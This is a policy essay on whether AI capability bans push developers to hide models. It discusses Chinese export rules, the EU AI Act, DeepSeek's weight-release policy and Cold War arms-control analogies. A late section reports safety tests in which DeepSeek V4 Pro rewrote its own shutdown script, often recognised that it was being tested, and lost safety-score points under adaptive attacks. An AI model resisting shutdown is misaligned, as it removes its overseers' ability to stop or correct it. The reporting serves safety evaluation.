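Some of the listed technologies sound more like things a capability ban would target. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson said that criminals or other non-state groups might use such technology against critical infrastructure. Even here, the draft covers only exports, so a Chinese company could still develop the technology. The spokesperson did not say whether the automatic licences for open-sourcing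 would cover technology on the prohibited list.

The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised list comes into force, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of it. This includes exports that had started but were not complete on 16 October. Each company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, and must report the technology's sender, recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the process for their open releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), so it apparently covers open releases too. Registration gives the ministry information about planned exports, including some it would not otherwise have until a release.

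The public could comment until 15 November. No final list appears to have followed by early December, so the licensing scheme was still a draft while the registration duty remained in force.

RANE, citing Reuters, reports that government officials who met AI companies before the draft also discussed treating leaks or theft of proprietary models as offences under the National Security Law. This could help keep dangerous weights from spreading, but it could make hidden models harder to find, because fewer employees would reveal them if they could go to prison for leaking.

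### The European exemption and where it stops

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. Publishing the weights reduces these duties, but only for models below a certain level of risk.

To qualify for the exemption, a company must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It then does not have to prepare the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Meta's Llama models would probably not qualify, because their licence is too restrictive.

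The exemption from documentation ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese thresholds, though a company can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. The hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters would fall just below the European threshold. Developers of models above it, whether open or closed, have to document and test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

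The same duties may be harder to meet with an open model, because its developer cannot monitor or fix other people's copies. Protecting the weights from theft is also pointless once anyone can download them. So the Act may encourage developers to keep models above the threshold closed, even though it doesn't ban publishing them. Crossing the threshold also adds more duties for an open developer than for a closed one, because the open developer takes on the new duties and loses its exemption from those the closed developer already had.

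The Act gives companies no reason to sell a model secretly in Europe, but it leaves some room for internal-only models because its duties generally begin when a model reaches the market. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, excludes a model used purely for internal processes, provided that these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could use this exclusion to avoid the duties, but it would have to give up selling access to the model in Europe. That would be a major loss for most commercial developers, but would probably matter little to a company that mainly wants the model for its own research.

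### Chinese proposals to close the most dangerous models

Two Chinese scholars have proposed something much nearer to a publication ban. Both proposals come from Cheung and Wang, and neither is law.

Huang Li wants the government to draw up a negative list of models that developers may not release openly. It would include any model whose published weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The list would define models by capability but forbid only their open release. A developer could still build a listed model and offer it as a hosted service, unless another rule forbade that.

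The part about vulnerabilities could cover many models. Finding flaws is a normal part of writing software, and RANE describes GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding them. Read literally, Huang's list would bar developers from publishing any model with that ability, and probably many weaker ones. The list would need a threshold for how serious the flaws must be or how hard they must be to find. Without one, a cautious developer might stop publishing capable coding models.

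Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three tiers of regulation at a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court held in May 2026. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file with regulators. Strategic and frontier technology would face substantive export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not release core technology that affects national security, or would open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

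Chen's middle tier looks stricter than the draft that followed in October, under which even a restricted model could usually get an automatic licence for open release. A security assessment would at least involve examining the model, which might produce evidence about its capabilities before publication. But that evidence would be public only if the government released the results or let outsiders check them. The top tier could be based on national importance as much as on danger, so it might close a model because it was valuable to the state, even if it posed little risk.

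## How have open-weight developers and Beijing acted so far?

Neither the United States nor China has banned a capability outright, so there is no record of how developers respond to such a ban. The closest evidence would come from a company that usually publishes its weights but withholds one model because it is too capable. That evidence would be weak if the company could make more money by selling access to the model than by releasing its weights.

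The company's decision to withhold the model would support the argument that bans drive dangerous models into hiding only if the company feared prosecution for having built it. A company with that fear has good reason to say nothing about what the model can do, whereas one that thinks the model is too dangerous to publish can say so and still host it.

No clear case of either kind had emerged by early December 2026. The closest was a new policy from DeepSeek, which normally publishes its weights, stating when it would refuse to publish them.

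### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek put a 12-page summary of the policy on its website on 3 December. Cheng (2026) gives the fullest account in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The company said it would keep publishing weights, partly because this speeds up research and lets outsiders inspect its models. But it will now assess releasing models for download separately from hosting them on its website and API. As ChinaTechNews explains in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model approved for hosting does not automatically qualify for open release.

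DeepSeek distinguishes between hosted models and downloadable weights because its servers can filter harmful requests and answers, but those filters don't come with downloaded weights. So before it publishes a model's weights, it will test the model with the filters off. This test is milder than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss because it leaves in place the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model.

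The tests cover four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large numbers of people
- loss of control, where people can no longer steer a model or shut it down

In each area, DeepSeek compares the model with those other developers have already released and gives it one of three ratings. The ratings are separate, so a model could be mediocre overall and still get the highest rating for biology (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

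| Rating | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Compare the risk with its red lines, apply safeguards, test without guardrails, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
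| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | Show that the remaining risk falls short of the red lines by a safe margin, record this internally and get the committee's approval |

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams including management, safety, law and product. It can invite outside experts but does not have to, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). ChinaTechNews adds that staff who run safety tests must be independent of those who manage releases. The committee is less independent, since some members presumably want the company's products to reach as many people as possible.

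DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation. Guancha reports that the red lines depend on where people use the model, who might misuse it, and what it would enable them to do. A model could therefore have a dangerous capability without crossing a red line, so the policy is looser than a ban on the capability itself.

DeepSeek also considers whether a model tends to use its abilities. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so. The lack of such a tendency is less reassuring in an open model, because anyone can fine-tune it to be more deceptive.

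If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It could also keep hosting a model whose weights it refuses to publish, provided the hosted version passes its own assessment. Foreign customers would then have to send their data to DeepSeek's servers or download a less capable model.

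Outsiders would still learn something about a hosted model, because DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a short document describing the model, with every general-purpose release. The card will summarise the safety tests and give the reasons for the release. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models. If DeepSeek withheld the weights of an L3 model, outsiders would know it had done so but could not check whether the margin really was too small.

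### Ratings that depend on other companies' models

DeepSeek rates a model against its competitors, so the rating can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose DeepSeek's new model scores 50 on a test of hacking ability, the strongest open-weight model scores 48, and the leading hosted model scores 60. DeepSeek's model is rated L2 and needs the committee's approval. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 52, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval.

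This makes some sense in terms of marginal risk, as does the American AI Diffusion Framework's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one. But each release could lower the scrutiny of the next. DeepSeek has apparently considered this, since Cheng reports that its assessments will record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. It is unclear how much weight the committee will give the cumulative figure.

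DeepSeek sets the L3 boundary by the leading models available through an API. If American companies stopped offering their strongest models to customers, the boundary would stay where it was while DeepSeek's own models improved, and more of them would reach L3. That could lead DeepSeek to withhold more weights, even without any change in the law.

### A voluntary and untested policy

On 4 December, Guancha noticed that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and relied on copies that social media users had saved. It gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may only be correcting the document, but it can change or abandon the policy whenever it likes. Liu questions whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

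DeepSeek's earlier record is of limited help in judging this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 to test their models for severe threats and be more transparent. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but has been secretive about its safety tests. It had reportedly completed an assessment of severe risks by September 2025, but DIGITIMES, citing the South China Morning Post, could find no details of the assessment's scope or timing. Experts told the Post that Beijing's wariness about AI threats encouraged Chinese companies to withhold such information.

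DeepSeek has become more open about testing since then. It paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but let it appear in November 2026 without reviewing or vetoing the findings.

The policy works more like a publication ban, since DeepSeek can admit to having an L3 model without penalty. So even if DeepSeek withholds a model under the policy, that would not show that a ban on building dangerous models leads developers to hide them.

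A legal ban on building such models could also undermine the policy, because DeepSeek's internal record that a model came close to a red line could be used as evidence that the company broke the law.

### Releases that went ahead in 2026

While DeepSeek was working out when to withhold weights, Chinese companies were publishing some of the most capable open-weight models so far. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Cheung and Wang report that the model beat every rival in blind tests of web design code. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, said he was surprised that Beijing still let companies publish such a capable model.

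On 13 August DeepSeek launched the official version of V4 Pro, and Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. It was the first model Alibaba had opened from Max, its most capable line. *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) reports that Alibaba's own team had shown the model writing code for around 16 days without help.

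Alibaba's decision came a few weeks after the Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to Cheung and Wang, who cite a Reuters report of 7 July. If the prospect of limits alone made companies withdraw their weights, Alibaba should have been among the first to do so. Instead, it opened a kind of model that it had previously kept closed. It may have wanted to publish before any limits arrived, or officials may have privately reassured it.

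The October draft of China's export rules did not stop open releases either. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, reports that the two companies had registered for open release and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. The source was Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, which was trying to reassure companies that they could do business as usual. Neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax immediately confirmed the registrations. TechNode also reported that Alibaba had released another open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, by 4 December. That model is far smaller than Qwen3.8, so its release is weak evidence of how the government would treat a more dangerous one.

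None of these companies faced a penalty for building a model that was too capable, so their releases are poor evidence against the claim that a real ban would push developers toward closed programs. The releases do suggest that Chinese companies will tolerate some uncertainty about future rules, at least while the government tells them that open release remains welcome.

Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have both announced measures to make their advanced models less capable of carrying out cyberattacks, because of the risks of publishing weights. If these measures work even moderately well, a ban might do more to change the capabilities of open models than to stop companies from releasing them.

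### Why Beijing allows open release

The Chinese government could have stopped these releases. Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not regard the risks of Kimi K3 and similar models as unacceptable. Officials also had several reasons to want the models published.

Chinese developers' most important reason for releasing models openly is probably a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent as much as the United States. Cheung and Wang describe open release as a way to compensate, because developers around the world can improve a Chinese model at their own expense. It also helps companies that lack the chips to serve many users while training their next model, since people who download the weights run the model on their own hardware.

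Open weights help Chinese chipmakers too. Most AI software has long worked best on chips from the American company Nvidia, but a chipmaker such as Huawei can adapt its products to a model once it has the weights. Liang said this was quickly eroding Nvidia's advantage, although it still took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

Publishing models also gives China influence abroad. According to a spring 2026 Hugging Face report that Lv cites, Chinese open models overtook American ones for the first time, with 41 per cent of downloads worldwide. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them.

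China's government bodies, banks and armed forces need model weights because they want to run models offline, on classified data, without depending on a supplier that could cut them off.

Some of these reasons would no longer hold if hazardous models became a bigger concern. With a private copy from the developer, the army can use a model offline and Huawei could adapt its chips to it, so neither needs the weights to be public. Foreign influence and free help from foreign developers depend on wide release, though less capable models might provide a good deal of both. Beijing could therefore close its most dangerous models and keep many of the benefits of openness, which is roughly what the Chinese scholars who favour tiered rules have in mind.

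Cheung and Wang also interviewed a senior engineer at Z.ai, who thought that publishing the most advanced weights changed little because most people lack the computing power to run such models on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for the added risk from hostile states, but weaker for criminals, who may need to run a model only long enough to plan one attack. The engineer also works for a company that benefits from open release.

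Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will make Beijing change course, because its surveillance of the internet is already so thorough. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more plausible cause. Xi Jinping's speech in July left room for a change, since he encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

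The shortage of chips could also affect how Chinese developers would respond to a ban. In the invented example used earlier, a model was worth 60 to its developer if open and 40 if closed. Suppose a developer without enough chips to serve many customers could get only 20 from the closed model. If a ban on building the model clearly applied, the expected penalty for the closed version would still be 30, so the developer would do better to build nothing. If the developer were unsure whether the ban covered the model, it would publish when the chance of coverage was below two thirds and build nothing when the chance was higher, so it would never prefer to close the model.

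With these numbers, a chip shortage removes the incentive to hide. That could change if China's chip supply improved or the state paid developers to build models for its own use.

### Closing a model to sell access to it

Many companies keep models closed even though no safety rule requires it. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has kept its Doubao models closed. Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but sold access to Qwen 3 Max through its own service. According to Chinese media reports that Cheung and Wang cite, Alibaba's technical staff wanted to release the weights in full, while its managers were more concerned with revenue. The dispute may have contributed to a senior executive's departure. In August Alibaba opened a later Max model, Qwen3.8, so it had evidently not decided to keep its Max models closed permanently.

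Companies have also moved from closed to open when the market changed. Z.ai's main model was closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded Z.ai's leaders that they could give away the weights, become well known and still earn money from hosting. Li Zixuan, a Z.ai product director, added that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.ai had to be open to enter the American market. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that Baidu, which had also favoured closed models, has published some of its main ones.

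Meta has both open and closed models. In August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer and said it planned to do the same for its most capable model, Muse Spark 1.2. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 was closed at launch, but Lv thinks the company may publish it after releasing several newer versions, as it has done before. This pattern lets a company earn money from a model while it is among the best, then publish its weights once customers have moved on.

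Revenue explains these cases better than safety rules do. The companies changed their minds in response to competitors or customers, and none of the changes followed a new limit on capabilities. However, a company's most valuable model is often also its most dangerous, so the two explanations frequently predict the same behaviour. Managers who closed a model for both reasons might mention only safety because it sounds more respectable.

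The problem will be especially acute at DeepSeek. A model that matches the leading hosted ones would be L3, and DeepSeek might withhold its weights. Some months later, once competitors had released something better, the same model could drop to L2 and qualify for publication more easily. To outsiders, this would look just like selling access to its best model for a while and then releasing the weights. DeepSeek also has more reason to care about revenue than it used to, having raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October, according to Stan.

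DeepSeek's separate ratings for each risk area could help distinguish the two motives. Suppose it withheld the weights of a cheap, unremarkable model that was unusually good at biology, but released those of a better general model the same month. Commercial motives would be unlikely to explain this, because DeepSeek would be giving away the more valuable model. They would be even less likely if DeepSeek didn't host the biology model either, and so earned nothing from keeping the weights.

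## Did earlier arms bans push work into secrecy?

No AI developer has yet had to respond to a ban on building dangerous models, so the closest evidence comes from arms bans. Arms treaties bind governments, which can run secret programs for decades without customers, so this evidence is a better guide to what state AI programs would do than to what a company like DeepSeek would do.

### Nuclear tests after 1963

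On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three countries could still test underground, as long as no radioactive debris crossed their borders.

The treaty moved testing underground but did not slow it. The United States and the Soviet Union had carried out roughly 550 tests before they signed. They carried out nearly 1,200 more afterwards, all underground, where the Soviet Union had previously tested only twice. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that France and China did not sign, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Even so, fallout dropped sharply. Tests had nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the northern hemisphere's air by the mid-1960s, and the level has declined ever since.

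But analysts had learned a lot from fallout. In September 1949 an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up debris from the first Soviet bomb, and chemists worked out that the bomb had used plutonium. Debris from China's first test, in October 1964, showed that the bomb had used uranium, not the plutonium American analysts had expected. An underground explosion traps almost all of this material in the rock. A government would breach the treaty if enough escaped from its test to reach another country, so complying meant keeping this evidence within its own borders.

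Seismometers replaced only part of the lost information. They could usually show where and when a bomb went off and roughly how big it was, but not what was in it. Even estimates of size were disputed. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded that limit. Many seismologists disagreed, because the hard rock under the main Soviet test site carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a bomb of the same size looks bigger there. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site.

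People outside government could also detect nuclear tests with seismometers. The United States kept 204 of its underground tests secret until 1993, but the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had already identified more than a hundred of them from earthquake records.

The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to check for them. DocsTeach's *Test Ban Treaty* lists verification among the reasons the talks took eight years. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that most Cold War agreements covered arms that each side could monitor without the other's help. The United States wanted more inspections for underground tests than the Soviet Union would accept. Coe and Vaynman add in an appendix that the Soviet government thought compulsory inspections would amount to espionage.

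Governments negotiating over AI could end up with a similar compromise. They might ban the publication of dangerous weights, which is easy to check, but leave internal-only models alone because they can't agree on inspections. Dangerous work would then move out of public view without anyone breaking the agreement. Published weights, like fallout, are both a hazard and evidence of the work that produced them, so the agreement would remove both.

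The public would probably lose more evidence than it did after the 1963 nuclear test ban, because AI training has no equivalent of the seismic signal from an underground test. A large training run uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, so outsiders might notice that a data centre is busy. They could not tell from this whether it was training a new model or serving customers, let alone what the model could do.

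### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 looks like the best evidence that a ban drives work into hiding. It prohibited countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret program. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. Some were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

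The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Britain's original draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text.

The dates make it hard to blame the treaty for the program, though. The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in 1928, the same year it joined the Geneva Protocol. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* explains that the program did not violate the protocol, which only prohibited using such weapons. The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before countries signed the convention in April 1972 and more than three years before it took effect in March 1975. The expansion was mainly meant to apply the new techniques of molecular genetics, which would have been attractive even without a treaty.

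The treaty may still have contributed to the expansion. The Soviet Union had dropped its opposition to a ban earlier in 1971, so the officials who approved the expansion presumably knew that a ban was coming. They may have welcomed a treaty that kept their rivals disarmed.

The Soviets may also have suspected the Americans of cheating. The United States had announced the end of its own program in November 1969, but until mid-1971 American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviets that it was secretly continuing. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that this false information had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. Still, without inspections the United States had no easy way to show that it had stopped.

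The treaty probably did make the program harder to admit to, because after 1975 the Soviet Union would have been confessing to a breach rather than revealing an unpleasant but lawful program. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, which was civilian in name only. American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders about the program up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied its existence, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Russia admitted to the program in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin. Three military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

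Other governments had some warning. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued about the cause for more than a decade. The decisive evidence came from people who left the program. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected from Biopreparat in 1989, revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

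A large secret AI program might not leak quickly, even though many people would have to know about it. The Soviet program employed at least a thousand specialists in deadly pathogens, yet no Biopreparat scientist defected until 14 years after the treaty took effect. But employees of American AI companies can quit and talk to a newspaper, and some do, which Soviet scientists could not. The Soviet experience is therefore more relevant to a military AI program whose staff could go to prison for talking.

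Hiding an AI model would also be physically easier than hiding a biological weapons program. The Soviet Union needed production plants and an outdoor test site on an island in the Aral Sea, and it could not have moved them overnight. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few portable drives. A government could delete a prohibited model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere, so the inspectors would learn very little from watching the deletion.

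### What the silence on fission gave away

If a ban did make developers go quiet, outsiders might learn something from their silence. The usual example comes from the early 1940s, when physicists, though no law required it, stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a nuclear bomb possible.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried in early 1939 to keep research on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany. Under his plan, physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

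Many American and British physicists agreed to withhold their fission results, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. In April 1939 it published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. The paper prompted official research programs in Britain and Germany.

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. In June 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists then approved the harmless ones for publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers, rather like structured access today. Physical Review published many of the withheld papers in 1946, around the time the US Army was relaxing its wartime secrecy, according to APS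 News (2024).

The secrecy protected at least one important result. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, so they gave up on carbon and tried deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American result could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

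But the missing papers also attracted attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, Flyorov wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb, and that the Soviet Union should start its own program.

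Flyorov was right that the Allies were working on an atomic bomb, and he had good grounds for thinking so. Physicists' careers depend on publishing, so much that Szilard had suggested paying younger physicists to withhold their papers. When a whole field stopped publishing, there were few innocent explanations. The Americans hadn't hidden the censorship, either. TIME reported that scientific bodies had announced it and that Physical Review had shrunk to one issue a month.

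It is less clear that the letter made much difference. According to the historian David Holloway in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Moscow had already received a British report that a bomb was feasible, which a spy passed on in October 1941, but Soviet officials did nothing with it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, after further intelligence arrived, including some about German work. He did not make the bomb an urgent priority until after Hiroshima.

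Published research had alarmed Soviet scientists too. In February 1941, more than a year before Flyorov's letter, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged the government to work on atomic weapons, based mostly on papers from abroad. The Germans could have noticed the same gap in the journals as Flyorov, but Werner Heisenberg, their leading nuclear physicist, at first did not believe the news of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

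Outsiders would learn the most from an AI developer's silence if the developer had previously been open, as the physicists had been. If DeepSeek stopped publishing weights and didn't explain why, outsiders might reasonably suspect that it had built something dangerous.

Even a correct suspicion would be a poor substitute for public evidence. Flyorov could work out that a secret program probably existed, but not how well carbon worked in a reactor or how much uranium a bomb needed. Similarly, the public might guess that a company has a powerful model without knowing whether it can design a virus. The physicists could also publish their old papers after the war, whereas a developer that published its work on a prohibited model would be confessing to a crime.

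### Why governments turn inspectors away

Inspections might prevent another secret program like the Soviet one, but governments rarely accept them. Coe and Vaynman explain that an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal information that would help a rival attack the inspected country or out-arm it. If no inspection can detect cheating without creating that danger, the two countries can't make a deal that both will keep.

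Their model shows how good the inspections have to be. If we ignore the fact that people care less about the distant future, a country has no reason to cheat when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the most the cheat can lose if the deal collapses, G is what it gains from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The cheat loses S whether it succeeds or gets caught, because in the model everyone finds out about a finished weapon.

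Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 100, G is 400 and k is 5. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a 28 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, they need at least a 69 per cent chance. If any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would expose too many military secrets, the countries could make a deal over a weapon with the 10 per cent chance of success but not over one with the 20 per cent chance.

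Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. They did not limit aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspectors might have been able to check for this, but Britain did not want them to discover how poorly prepared it was for war.

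Iraq is the most worrying example. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, so American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. The United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, which gave him another reason to keep inspectors out. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that concealed the weapons programs also handled Saddam's personal security. Inspectors who learned enough to rule out a weapons program would therefore also have learned how to reach him.

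An AI regulator might be right to suspect a company that refuses a confidential inspection, but a government's refusal would be much weaker evidence. A government with no prohibited model might still turn inspectors away to protect its other secrets.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is especially difficult when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. Both seem to be true of AI, which suggests that the United States and China would find it very hard to inspect each other's military AI programs. The same model can write ordinary software or attack a power grid, so inspectors would have to examine what it can do as well as count the machines. AI is also advancing quickly, which raises the chance that a secret effort succeeds before anyone detects it.

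Inspections also pose a risk for AI that they did not pose for missiles. An inspector who steals a missile design still has to build the missile, but one who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Even an inspector who could only query the model might learn which attacks it is good at and how to defend against them.

If Coe and Vaynman's theory is right, the two governments are more likely to agree on limits that each can check alone, such as a ban on publishing certain weights. The Biological Weapons Convention fits the theory poorly, because both superpowers signed it even though neither could reliably monitor the other. The United States had already ended its program, so it gave up little by signing, and the Soviet Union violated the treaty. The two governments could likewise sign a broader capability ban without inspections and not keep it.

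Narrower inspections can sometimes verify compliance without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, before realising that it couldn't accept such inspections of its own sites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 instead allowed intrusive inspections that excluded the most sensitive installations. For one missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles. An AI equivalent would have to show whether a model had a banned capability without revealing its weights or its other capabilities.

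Commercial developers should be easier to inspect than armies. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky where civilian firms own the sites and keep few military secrets there. A company worries about leaks to competitors, but its own government is unlikely to use an inspection to plan an attack on it. This advantage shrinks if the company also works for the military, because the government may then want to shield the company's models from inspectors as much as its own.

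## How much public evidence about capabilities comes from open weights?

If developers withheld their most dangerous models, the public would learn less about AI, though how much less depends on where its knowledge comes from now. Open weights give outsiders very good evidence about open models but only indirect evidence about the most capable models, which are closed. Even when weights are available, testers often use a hosted service instead.

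### A DeepSeek model that avoided shutdown

In Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, some tests gave the model a chance to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. The guardrails don't come with the weights, so someone running the model on its own would have seen this behaviour more than three times as often as someone who used only a guarded service.

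Concordia AI also attacked the model's safeguards, adjusting the attacks as it went. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Adding guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the biggest gain in biology.

Concordia AI got these results by sending requests through an API and studying the replies, so it did not need the weights. DeepSeek had commissioned the tests, and a closed developer could commission the same ones. The advantage of open weights is that a sceptic can rerun the unguarded test without asking DeepSeek. The 12 per cent figure is harder to check because it describes a guarded service that may have changed since.

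The rate in real use could be higher or lower than the 40 per cent figure. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised this kind of test, and it might then have behaved better than usual or treated the shutdown script as a puzzle to solve. The behaviour is probably not limited to one test, though. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese safety group, apparently Fangcun AI, had also found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

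### What a download adds

Remler (2026) points out in *Red Lines*, an assessment of Chinese AI for a Washington think tank, that people who use a hosted model have no technical means of confirming that the company is running the model it advertises. They also cannot tell whether the company's server has altered the reply. Testers who run the weights on their own machines can rule out both problems.

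The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this when it tested Chinese models for political bias. It asked them 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Chinese and English, and measured how many Communist Party talking points appeared in the answers. According to Remler, DeepSeek's R1 scored 9.3 per cent in Chinese, and a version released four months later scored 25.7 per cent. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 25 per cent, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent. Because CAISI ran the Chinese models locally, it could attribute their scores to the weights rather than to a censor on the company's server.

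A local copy helps people testing for dangerous capabilities for the same reason it helps those testing for political bias: the provider's filter can't affect the results.

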